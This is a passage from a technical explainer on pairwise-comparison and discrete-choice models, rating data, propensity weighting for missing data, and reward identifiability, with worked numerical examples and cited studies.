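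Builders of language models have little choice but to estimate utility from features of the responses. According to Fang and colleagues, the HH-RLHF dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness contains about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears only once. A neural network therefore computes a score from the text of the prompt and response, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The likelihood is no longer concave in those weights, so different training runs may reach different solutions. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two language models, has about 136,000 comparisons among only 53 models, which is plenty to estimate a separate utility for each model.

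### What choices leave undetermined

Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility leaves them unchanged. Analysts therefore set one option's utility to zero or make the utilities sum to zero. Either convention is harmless as long as nobody reads zero as the point where an option stops being worth having. If A, B and C are all terrible, their fitted utilities could be the same as if all three were excellent. Offering "none of these" as an option and setting its utility to zero gives the scale a meaningful zero, much as the option of no screening did in the British screening survey.

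The scale of utility also can't be separated from the amount of noise. If the errors are $\tau$ times as large, the logit formula uses $u_i/\tau$ in place of $u_i$, so doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every probability unchanged. Bierlaire stresses in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale exists even though the data don't identify it, and that it matters once someone applies the model. Software normally fixes the noise at a standard size, so a utility gap of 1 between two options means that people choose the better one about 73% of the time.

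A careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can produce identical estimates, so a larger fitted gap doesn't show that someone cares more. Predictions also go wrong when the amount of noise changes. If people rush through a survey and make errors twice as large as they would in a real purchase, A's 75% win rate over B in the survey becomes 90% in the shop, because halving the noise squares the odds, from 3:1 to 9:1. Ratios of weights are safer because the unknown scale cancels. The screening survey's rate of about eleven false alarms per missed cancer is one such ratio.

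The comparisons must also link all the options. Suppose that viewers have compared A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D. Adding 10 to the utilities of both C and D changes none of the predictions for the recorded pairs, so the data can't show whether C is better than A. A graph with a dot for each option and a line between each compared pair must be connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any dot to any other. Choosing a zero point then fixes every utility.

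A connected graph still doesn't guarantee finite estimates. If A wins all its comparisons, raising its utility always increases the likelihood, so there is no maximum. Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite maximum exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. Analysts can avoid the problem by penalising large utilities or adding imaginary results. For example, if A beat B in all 100 comparisons, adding one imaginary win for each side gives odds of 101 to 1 and a utility gap of about 4.6. Adding two for each side instead gives odds of 51 to 1 and a gap of about 3.9, so the estimate depends heavily on how many imaginary wins are added.

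Utilities for a large collection can be estimated by comparing only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Fang and colleagues report that if pairs are a random sample, all the estimated utilities become accurate together once each pair's chance of inclusion exceeds some multiple of $(\ln n)/n$, where $n$ is the number of options. A random sample needs about this many pairs just to link all the options through chains of comparisons. For 1,000 videos, $(\ln n)/n$ corresponds to roughly 3,450 of the 499,500 possible pairs, although the theory requires a constant multiple of that and practical accuracy may take many more. Real comparisons are rarely spread so evenly. Tennis players, for instance, mostly face others from their own era. Fang and colleagues say that there is still no general theory for unevenly spread comparisons.

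Options that share a scoring function don't need a connected graph of comparisons. In HH-RLHF, people never compare answers to different prompts, but the same network scores all the answers, so what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. The network's assumptions about which texts are alike replace the missing direct comparisons.

### Red buses and blue buses

In the logit model, the odds between two options are $e^{u_i - u_j}$ whatever else is on the menu. This is Luce's requirement again, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets an analyst predict choices from menus that nobody has faced. McFadden proved that it also lets the analyst estimate the weights from the chosen option and a random sample of the others, with a correction if the sampling favours some options. This helps a platform with millions of videos, if it knows which ones the viewer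 could have picked.

In the best-known counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus, so the two options have equal utility. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. Under the model, the odds between car and blue bus must stay at 1 to 1, and the two buses must be equally popular, so the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. But drivers have no reason to switch because of the paint, so half of commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each bus. (Betancourt notes that the model's prediction would be more sensible if the extra bus reduced waiting times.) A recommender that uses this model will make the same mistake when it adds a near-copy of a popular video, and will overestimate how many viewers will leave other videos for the pair.

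Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this problem. If people split evenly between car and blue bus, between car and red bus, and between the two buses, Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with three equal utilities. Its predictions are wrong only when all three options are offered together.

Nested logit deals with the problem by letting similar options share some of their noise. The analyst puts the buses in one group, or nest, with a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. In McFadden's formula, the chance of driving is

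$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{u_{\text{car}}}}{e^{u_{\text{car}}} + \big(e^{u_{\text{red}}/(1-s)} + e^{u_{\text{blue}}/(1-s)}\big)^{1-s}} .$$

When all three utilities are equal, this is $1/(1 + 2^{1-s})$. It equals 1/3 at $s = 0$, where the model reduces to plain logit, rises to about 0.41 at $s = 0.5$, and approaches 1/2 as $s$ approaches 1. The analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together. Within a nest, the odds between two options still do not depend on any other option.

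Mixed logit instead assumes that the weights or utilities vary between people, and averages the logit formula over them. McFadden's 1976 survey contains an early version. Suppose half the commuters favour the car over a bus by 9 to 1, and the other half favour a bus by the same ratio. With one bus, half of all commuters drive. With two identical buses, the share who drive falls to 9/11 in the first group and 1/19 in the second, which averages 44%. Each group follows plain logit, but the population loses fewer drivers than plain logit predicts because the second bus mostly takes passengers from the first.

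Both remedies need more varied data. Betancourt points out that data from a single choice set cannot show how people substitute one option for another, however much of it there is. If every commuter chooses among a car, a red bus and a blue bus, and the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, plain logit fits exactly by giving the car a utility $\ln 2$ above each bus. Its error appears only when the red bus is withdrawn. Plain logit then predicts that two-thirds of commuters will drive, while a nested model that treats the buses as very similar predicts that half will. The analyst therefore needs some choice sets that include the similar option and some that omit it. For mixed logit, several choices by the same person also help, because they show whether someone who took one bus tends to take the other when the first is missing. Mixed logit also requires the analyst to assume a shape for the distribution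 of tastes, and a more flexible shape takes more data to estimate.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry to data that violate it

People fit Bradley–Terry to all sorts of data without knowing whether it holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what they get. For each pair, let $p$ be the true probability that the first option wins and $q$ the fitted one. With unlimited data, fitting the model minimises the average of

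$$p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

where each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when $q = p$, so the fit is exact if Bradley–Terry holds. Otherwise the fit is the closest Bradley–Terry model, where "closest" depends on which pairs the data contain.

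The earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 55%. The last two columns of the table differ only in the number of comparisons between A and C.

| | True rate | Fit with 100 comparisons of each pair | Fit with 1,000 comparisons of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 75% | 65% | 61% |
| A beats C | 55% | 65% | 56% |
| B beats C | 60% | 50% | 46% |

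With equal numbers of comparisons, B and C each win 85 times, so the model gives them the same utility even though B wins 60% of their direct contests. With ten times as many comparisons between A and C, the model puts C above B, although nobody's preferences have changed. The extra data keep the estimated utilities of A and C close together, which makes the model's errors on the other two pairs larger.

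More data of the same kind don't remove such errors. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences over 16 items that fit Bradley–Terry exactly, then altered them so that the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same but no longer fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores converged to the same target in both cases, so checking convergence alone would not reveal the poor fit. But the average error in predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and only to 6.6 for the altered ones.

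Preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model if, for any given prompt, the collector draws winning and losing responses independently from two pools. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Some datasets contain pairs in which someone made the winner by editing the loser, which breaks the independence. This is a reason to doubt the model but doesn't rule it out, since preferences can fit Bradley–Terry even without independent draws.

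### Choosing the next comparison

Each comparison takes somebody's time, so it helps to choose the most informative ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison carries $p(1-p)$ of information about the utility gap, where $p$ is the probability that a given option is chosen. This is 0.25 when both options are equally likely to be chosen, 0.09 when one is chosen 90% of the time and about 0.01 when one is chosen 99% of the time. It takes about 25 comparisons at 99% to learn as much about a gap as one comparison between equally matched options. But equally matched options aren't always the best ones to compare. If a thousand people have already compared A with B, another answer adds little, while a first comparison between two unconnected groups of videos makes it possible to put both groups on one scale.

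The choice also depends on what the builder wants to know. A recommender picking five videos for a homepage doesn't need the order of the worst fifty. In *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how to find the best $k$ options with a chosen probability of error. After every answer, their algorithm estimates the utilities and looks for the pairs of options, one inside the current top $k$ and one outside, whose order is least certain. It then favours the comparisons that would best settle the order of those pairs, which may involve a third option, but still tries every pair occasionally. They prove that no method needs fewer comparisons on average as the permitted error approaches zero. In simulations with a permitted error of 1%, the algorithm beat existing methods when utilities were random within a fixed range. With many equally spaced options,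 some older methods finished sooner because the algorithm's stopping rule was too cautious.

By Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, an algorithm that chooses comparisons also chooses the weights in the fit. If Bradley–Terry is wrong, a different sampling rule can therefore produce a different ranking, as it did for B and C. Goldberger and Rudi tested their algorithm on win rates that no set of utilities would generate, and it found the correct top group in every simulation. But those win rates obeyed strong stochastic transitivity, so the test didn't include cases in which A beats B 75% of the time and C only 55%. A builder who suspects such cases can set aside some randomly chosen pairs, including pairs that the algorithm would skip, and compare the predicted win rates with the real ones.

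## Learning from ratings and from incomplete records

Most recommenders can't choose which comparisons people make, so they learn from the ratings users happen to give and from logs of what users did with the items on their screens. People interpret rating scales differently, and nearly all possible ratings are missing.

### What a star rating measures

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write person $i$'s rating of film $m$ as a sum of four parts:

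$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im} .$$

Here $q_m$ is the film's general appeal, $\mu_i$ is how generously the person uses the scale, $\tau_{im}$ is how well the film suits this person in particular, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is noise, such as the viewer's mood that evening. A recommender needs $q_m + \tau_{im}$. The person's generosity raises or lowers all their ratings together, so it doesn't affect which film they prefer.

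Matrix factorisation, a standard method for predicting ratings, estimates the first three parts:

$$\hat y_{im} = c + a_i + b_m + v_i \cdot w_m .$$

The constant $c$ sets the general level of ratings, $a_i$ and $b_m$ are offsets for the user and the film, and $v_i$ and $w_m$ are short lists of numbers that describe the user's tastes and the film's features. Training sets all these numbers to minimise the squared error on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values in $v$ and $w$. Nobody decides in advance what the features mean. If $c$ is 3.5, a strict user has an offset of −0.5, a good film has an offset of 0.6, and the lists are $(1, -0.5)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$, then the dot product of the lists is 0.4 and the predicted rating is $3.5 - 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 4.0$.

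Squared error treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. An ordinal model drops that assumption. It gives each person a set of thresholds $t_{i1} < t_{i2} < t_{i3} < t_{i4}$, and the person awards more than $k$ stars when their utility plus noise exceeds $t_{ik}$. With logistic noise,

$$P(\text{more than } k \text{ stars}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{im} - t_{ik})}} .$$

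Koren and Sill's OrdRec (2011) is a recommender of this type. The utility $u_{im}$ can come from matrix factorisation, so the two methods can be combined.

Suppose two viewers have the same utilities for three films but different thresholds. Without noise, they would give these stars:

| | Utility to both | Generous viewer (thresholds −3, −2, −1, 0) | Strict viewer (thresholds −1, 0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
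| Film A | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Film B | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Film C | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |

User offsets would remove most of the difference, since the generous viewer's average is 4.7 and the strict viewer's is 3. But the generous viewer gives both A and B the maximum five stars, so no offset can recover their preference for A. If ratings are noisy, some of that preference shows in how often each film gets five stars, which is 82% of the time for A and 62% for B. Estimating personal thresholds takes many ratings from each person, and it still doesn't settle whether the strict viewer is sparing with stars or enjoys films less, because adding 1 to all of a person's utilities and thresholds leaves every prediction unchanged.

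### Noise and displayed predictions

People often rate the same film differently at different times. If a viewer gives a film four stars half the time and five stars the other half, the best possible prediction is 4.5, which is wrong by half a star every time. Researchers call this limit on accuracy the magic barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) tested three recommenders on several rounds of ratings, in which the same users rated the same films, and found that the recommenders' ranking could change from one round to the next. A small lead in accuracy may therefore be due only to when people gave their ratings.

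Data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run for research, give a rough idea of how much two judgements by the same person can differ. In 2023 and 2024 the site asked members to predict their ratings of films they said they hadn't seen. Some had rated the film years earlier, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found a correlation of 0.67 between these members' predictions and their old ratings. For films that were new to members, predictions differed from later ratings by 0.61 stars on average. Both figures probably overstate the noise in ratings, because a film can also be better or worse than a person expected.

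Some of the variation is systematic. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found that people tend to give a low rating after a low one and a high rating after a high one. Ratings also shift toward the prediction a site displays. Cosley and colleagues tested this in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) by showing people false predictions for films they had already rated. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, people were fairly consistent when they rated the films again but tended to move toward the false prediction, and some changed from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse.

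*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports laboratory experiments in which people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. False predictions shifted these ratings too, and it made no difference whether people saw the prediction before or after the programme. A site that shows predictions to help people choose therefore can't prevent this effect by hiding them when it asks for a rating.

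Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, point out that sites use the same ratings to measure the accuracy of their predictions and to train the next model. Suppose a viewer thinks a film deserves three stars, sees a prediction of four and gives it 3.5. The site records an error of half a star when the real error was a full star, and the next model learns from the inflated rating.

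### Ratings or comparisons

Boroomand and Wright (2025), in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, argue for replacing ratings with pairwise comparisons. They cite studies in which people answered comparisons faster than they gave ratings, and their answers were about 20% more stable over time. They also note that a model can predict ratings accurately and still rank items in the wrong order. If a user's true ratings for two items are 4.32 and 4.24 and the model predicts 4.27 and 4.30, both predictions are within 0.06 of the true ratings, but the model recommends the item the user likes less.

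Ratings give more information per answer than comparisons do. Twenty films form 190 pairs, and twenty star ratings can order up to 160 of them if the viewer spreads the films evenly over the five levels. Sorting the twenty films completely by comparisons can take 62 questions or more, even if the viewer never makes a mistake. A rating also gives some indication of whether the person liked the film at all, and people usually rate a film after watching it.

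This last point matters most when users are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts any recommendation that isn't clearly worse than the alternatives and learns from the result. The system sees only acceptances and rejections. The number of recommendations it needs to find the best option with error probability $\delta$ grows like $1/\delta$. If it could see how satisfied the user was each time, the number would grow like $\log(1/\delta)$. Cutting $\delta$ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of recommendations by about 10 when the system sees only acceptances and rejections, and by about 1.5 when it sees satisfaction.

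A recommender can judge each rating against the same person's other ratings, so the complaint that people use scales differently is weaker than it seems. Asking people to compare items directly is most useful where their ratings tie, as with the generous viewer's two five-star films. A builder who can ask for both could use ratings to sort the collection roughly and comparisons to separate the films at the top.

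Asking MovieLens members to guess their ratings worked well when they answered, but they ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts. Members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54–0.59 for recommenders that Chen, Zheng and Zhu trained. Adding the guess to all the machine predictions reduced the squared error by 26%. However, the trained recommenders ranked a member's own films about as well as members did.

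### Why the missing records matter

People mostly watch films they expect to like, and they rate what they have watched, so the average of a site's ratings is usually too high. Missing ratings would do little harm if they were a random selection, but here the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random".

Clicks have a similar problem, called position bias, because people look mainly at the top of a list. Suppose a service shows two videos 1,000 times each, one in the top row, where 80% of viewers look, and one in the fifth row, where 20% look. The first gets 160 clicks and the second gets 60. Among the people who looked, 20% clicked on the first and 30% on the second, so the second video is more attractive even though it got fewer clicks. The service can estimate how many people look at each row by swapping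 videos between rows at random.

Exposure bias arises because the system chooses which items users see. If it mostly recommends popular items, most of its new data will be about those items, and a model trained on that data will tend to recommend them again. An item that the system never shows gets no clicks, even if users would want it.

A choice model can also go wrong when the system picks menus to suit the user, a problem that *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) examines. Suppose 1,000 horror fans would choose a horror film over a drama 80% of the time, and 1,000 other viewers would do so 20% of the time. If everyone faced this choice, horror would win half the time. But if the recommender offers the pair to 900 of the fans and 100 of the others, horror wins 740 of the 1,000 choices, and a model that ignores how the recommender picked the menus will estimate that the typical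 viewer prefers horror by almost three to one. An analyst who has the information the recommender used can correct this by counting each fan's choice $1/0.9$ times and each other viewer's choice $1/0.1$ times, which brings horror's share back to 50%.

The correction also needs an accurate record of the menu, which the log doesn't provide if some viewers never scrolled down to the drama.

### Weighting by propensity

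The same weighting works for ratings. Suppose that 50 users would give an item five stars and 50 would give it one. People who love it rate it with probability 0.4, and people who hate it with probability 0.1. The site can expect 20 fives and 5 ones, with a mean of $(20 \times 5 + 5 \times 1)/25 = 4.2$. The true mean is 3.0. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its propensity gives

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{20 \times 5}{0.4} + \frac{5 \times 1}{0.1}\right) = \frac{250 + 50}{100} = 3.0 .$$

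Each five-star rating stands for 2.5 people and each one-star rating for ten.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, introduced this correction to matrix factorisation for recommenders, though survey statisticians had long used it. They treat showing someone a film like giving a patient a drug, where the aim is also to learn what would have happened to people who didn't get it. If $P_{ui}$ is the propensity for user $u$ and item $i$, and $\delta_{ui}$ is any quantity that the analyst wants to average, such as the squared error of a prediction, the estimate is

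$$\hat R = \frac{1}{UI} \sum_{\text{observed } (u,i)} \frac{\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}} ,$$

where $U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items. Each term enters the sum with probability $P_{ui}$ and then counts $1/P_{ui}$ times, so on average it counts once. This requires every propensity to be above zero. No weight can make up for an item that a user had no chance of rating.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If seven people who hate the item happen to rate it instead of five, the formula gives $(250 + 70)/100 = 3.2$, so two extra one-star ratings raise the estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users gives $320/120 \approx 2.7$, so the extra ratings lower the estimate, as they should. Schnabel and colleagues note that this version often varies less but has a small bias.

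They tested both versions of the weighted estimate on a MovieLens dataset. They first filled in all the missing ratings, so that they knew the true values, and then hid 95% of them, with low ratings the most likely to be hidden. One set of predictions gave five stars in some cases where the true rating was one, and another made the same number of errors where the true rating was four. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars and the second 0.026. Averaging over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order because hardly any of the one-star ratings were visible. Both weighted estimates matched the true errors.

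### Where the propensities come from

A platform that picks items at random with known probabilities knows its propensities. When users decide what to rate, someone has to estimate them, and the log alone isn't enough. Each of these populations would be expected to produce 20 fives, 5 ones and 75 blanks:

| Would give 5 stars | Would give 1 star | Chance of rating (5 stars, 1 star) | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
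| 95 | 5 | 0.21, 1 | 4.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.25, 0.25 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.4, 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 1, 0.0625 | 1.8 |

The first and last rows show the extremes of the possible mean. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, state the general rule, which comes from the economist Charles Manski. The analyst fills every blank with the lowest rating to get the lowest possible mean, and with the highest rating to get the highest. On a five-point scale, the gap between the two means is four times the share of missing ratings, here $4 \times 0.75 = 3$. A larger log with the same share of missing ratings doesn't narrow the gap.

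A small random sample can settle the matter. Suppose the site asks some randomly chosen users to rate the item, and half give it five stars. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{rates} \mid 5) = \frac{P(5 \mid \text{rated}) \times P(\text{rated})}{P(5)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.5} = 0.4 ,$$

and the same calculation for one star gives $0.2 \times 0.25/0.5 = 0.1$. The first two numbers in each calculation come from the log, and only the last requires the sample.

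The sample is big enough to show that the mean is 3.0 and to estimate how common each star level is, but it may be far too small to estimate individual tastes. With the weights, the site can learn those tastes from the log, its much larger collection of ordinary ratings. This works if the chance of rating depends only on how many stars the person would give, and if most people in the sample actually answer.

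Schnabel and colleagues tried this on ratings of songs by 15,400 Yahoo users, who had given more than 300,000 ratings to songs of their own choosing. Of these users, 5,400 also rated ten randomly chosen songs each. The researchers used 5% of the random ratings (about 2,700) to estimate propensities and the rest as a test. Weighting reduced the squared error of matrix factorisation from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, 290 people shopped for coats in a simulated online store, and each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time the researchers estimated propensities from features such as age, gender and the type of coat, without any random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller gain to the missing random sample, but estimating propensities from features does require the stronger assumption that nothing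 outside the recorded features affects both whether people rate an item and how much they like it. This assumption could easily fail, for example if a friend's recommendation affects both.

*Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) objects that most real recommenders have no random ratings. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) uses only observed ratings and reports better recommendations than Schnabel and colleagues' method. But as the table shows, any method that gets a single answer from the log must add an assumption that can't be confirmed from the log. Doubly robust estimators, which *StableDR* (2022) develops further, reduce the dependence on propensities. They start from a prediction for every missing entry and use the weights only to correct errors in those predictions. The result is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities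 are right, but both can be wrong.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong instead use other information about the people who gave no rating. A company may have a transcript of every customer's conversation with its support staff, and a language model can label each one as satisfactory or not. Suppose every customer would give either one star or five, and the model labels 90% of conversations satisfactory among customers who gave five stars and 20% among those who gave one. If it labels 55% of all conversations satisfactory, half of all customers would give five stars, because $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. The labels can be inaccurate, as long as they are equally inaccurate for customers with the same opinion whether or not they left a rating. This assumption would fail if, for example, customers who write angry messages were more likely to leave a rating than equally dissatisfied customers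 who stay polite. With more star levels than labels, the method usually gives a range instead of a single answer. In tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, the ranges were about 89% narrower than those without the labels.

### Correcting choices as well as ratings

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, apply propensity weights to purchases. They used 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online wine retailer in Taiwan, and grouped the wines by region, grape and price. They treated buying from one group and not another as a preference for the first, which gave a partial ranking for each customer. They then fitted a logit model in which utility depends on region, grape, price and learned features like those in matrix factorisation. They weighted each comparison between groups $j$ and $k$ by $1/(\pi_j \pi_k)$, where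 $\pi_j$ is the estimated probability that a customer would consider group $j$.

The researchers tested the model by having it recommend ten groups to each customer, all of which the customer hadn't bought before. On average, its lists included 9.1% of the new groups that customers went on to buy, compared with 7.6% for a list of the most popular groups. About 3.0% of the model's suggestions led to a purchase, against 2.5% for the popular list. Versions that used only the wine's attributes or only the learned features did worse than the popular list.

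These results don't show that the weighting helped, because the comparison has no unweighted version of the full model. The weights are also doubtful. The researchers treat a pair of groups as observable for a customer who bought from exactly one of them, so two groups that everybody saw and nobody bought from would count as never observed. The weights are supposed to separate exposure from taste, but purchases depend on both. The preference data have the same weakness, since a customer who never bought a Chilean red may never have come across one.

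*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) starts from logs that record the menu of options each user saw. A choice model can then allow for competition, because an item that loses to a very popular rival may still be good. How much it should allow for competition depends on how the noise in users' choices is distributed. Suppose three items have utilities 3, 1 and 2. With only the first two on the menu, the logit and exponomial models both predict that 88.1% of people choose the first. When the third is added, both predict that 24.5% choose it, but the logit model predicts that 9.0% choose the second item, while the exponomial model predicts 5.3%.

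Krause and Oosterhuis estimate the shape of the noise from the choices instead of assuming it. They use the integral behind the logit formula but replace the Gumbel distribution with an unknown one. They build this distribution as a weighted average of S-shaped curves (five were enough in their tests) and adjust the curves and the utilities together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

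The method was tested on simulated users, whose true noise was known. When the noise had two peaks, which neither standard model assumes, the divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities was 0.34 for the learned model, 0.63 for the exponomial and 1.11 for the logit. When the noise was Gumbel, the logit model did better (0.03 against 0.09). All three models ranked items almost equally well, so the shape of the noise hardly matters when a builder only needs a ranking and the menus are random.

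It matters more when menus aren't random. In another test, 25 items appeared only alongside very popular rivals in one dataset and only alongside unpopular ones in another. A model that accounts properly for competition should rank the 25 items the same way in both. Under the noise distribution that the exponomial model assumes, the logit model's rankings differed between the two datasets by 6.4 places on average, the exponomial model's by 2.0 and the learned model's by 1.6. Showing some items nearly twice as often as others, without changing the strength of their rivals, moved them in the rankings by less than one place in every model.

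The simulated users each made up to 500 choices from four-item menus, and the researchers knew exactly which items were on each menu. Real users make far fewer choices, and may ignore part of the menu or find items elsewhere. The learned model also assumes that the noise is independent between items, so it would still make the logit model's mistake with the red and blue buses.

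## What the data cannot determine

If a video service's viewers like exactly the videos they finish, its records cannot determine how much of a video's value to credit to likes and how much to finishes. This does not affect the ranking as long as viewers keep behaving this way, because every formula that fits the records ranks the videos identically.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a general test. They study reward functions, which give a number to each step in a sequence of decisions. Let $f$ be the function that turns a reward function into the unlimited data it would produce. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same class if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, and data from this source can narrow the candidates to one class but no further. Now let $g$ turn a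 reward function into whatever the builder needs, such as the best policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation). The data are sufficient for that purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

that is, if all the candidates in a class call for the same decision. The arbitrary zero of a choice model, for instance, makes no difference to a service that only has to pick the best of five videos.

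### Moving rewards along a path

Sequences of decisions create an ambiguity that single choices don't have. Suppose a viewer on a home page can start a film straight away or open a preview first. The three states are the home page, the preview and the end of the film. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts for 10% less with every step the viewer waits for it. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards.

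| Step | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Home page to preview | 0 | 9 |
| Preview to end of film | 10 | 0 |
| Home page to end of film | 8 | 8 |
| **Return with the preview** | $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ | $9 + 0.9 \times 0 = 9$ |
| **Return without it** | 8 | 8 |

A viewer with reward function $R$ values the preview only because it makes the film better, while a viewer with $R'$ gets all their pleasure from the preview itself. Both would open the preview first, so observing that choice doesn't show which reward function a viewer has.

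This is an example of potential shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, with zero for final states, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. In the example, $\Phi$ is 10 for the preview and 0 for the other two states. The formula adds a state's number when the person arrives and subtracts it when they leave, and after discounting these cancel. All that remains is $-\Phi(s)$ for the state where the path began. Every path from the same state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

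The two reward functions stop agreeing if the environment changes. Suppose the service builds a page of previews that don't lead to films, and that leaving the page is worth 0. Visiting it is then worth 0 under $R$ and 9 under $R'$, so sending the viewer straight to the film is better under $R$, while the page of previews is better under $R'$. Changing the discount factor can also make the two functions disagree. At 0.5, the return with the preview falls to 5 under $R$ but stays at 9 under $R'$.

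In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find this pattern for all the standard models of how people act on their rewards. The ambiguity is harmless if the builder uses the learned reward function in the environment where they learned it, but the function is not guaranteed to work in another. They also find that even a slightly wrong discount factor can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, a viewer with reward function $R$ and a discount factor of 0.5 would skip the preview, since 8 is more than 5. An analyst who assumed a factor of 0.9 would expect that viewer to open it, and would therefore wrongly rule out $R$.

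Uncertain outcomes add another ambiguity. Suppose a thumbnail leads to a good video half the time and a bad one otherwise. Rewards of 10 for the good video and 0 for the bad one give the click an average value of 5, but so do rewards of 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If the service improves its thumbnails so that 90% of clicks lead to the good video, the average value becomes 9, 5 or 1, respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the old data perfectly and still imply any average value wherever the chances change.

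### What each source identifies

A demonstration is a record of what somebody does at each step. In a comparison, somebody says which of two complete or partial sequences is better. The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data, ignoring rewards for steps that can never happen.

| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
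| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best in the states they visit | Yes |
| Demonstrations by someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how a step's reward divides among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons, complete sequences | At least the scale, and potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ for every starting state | Not always |
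| Noiseless comparisons, partial sequences | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the steps' rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
| Noisy comparisons, complete sequences | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ for every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons, partial sequences | Nothing | Yes |

The "yes" for optimal demonstrations has limited value, because a builder who has watched somebody act optimally could copy them. The results for noisy comparisons assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the analyst knows how noisy their choices are. If the noise level is unknown, the data cannot determine the scale either, as in any choice model.

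Noisy answers identify more about people's preferences than perfect ones do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Someone who compares outcomes without error will always prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, so their answers can't distinguish a win worth 11, which makes the gamble worth taking, from a win worth 9, which doesn't. With noise, people make fewer mistakes when the gap in value is larger. If the noise has the standard size, they will pick the safe result over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons when the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 when it is worth 11. The data therefore do identify whether the gamble is worth taking, but nobody will ever collect enough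 of them. With ten times as much noise, people would choose the win 71% of the time if it were worth 9 and 75% if it were worth 11, and a few thousand comparisons would be plenty to tell these apart.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either has alone, provided neither determines everything that the other does. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment, so a builder may learn more by watching people in a second environment than by asking a new kind of question in the first. For example, one visit to the page of previews would distinguish $R$ from $R'$.

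### Comparing partial sequences

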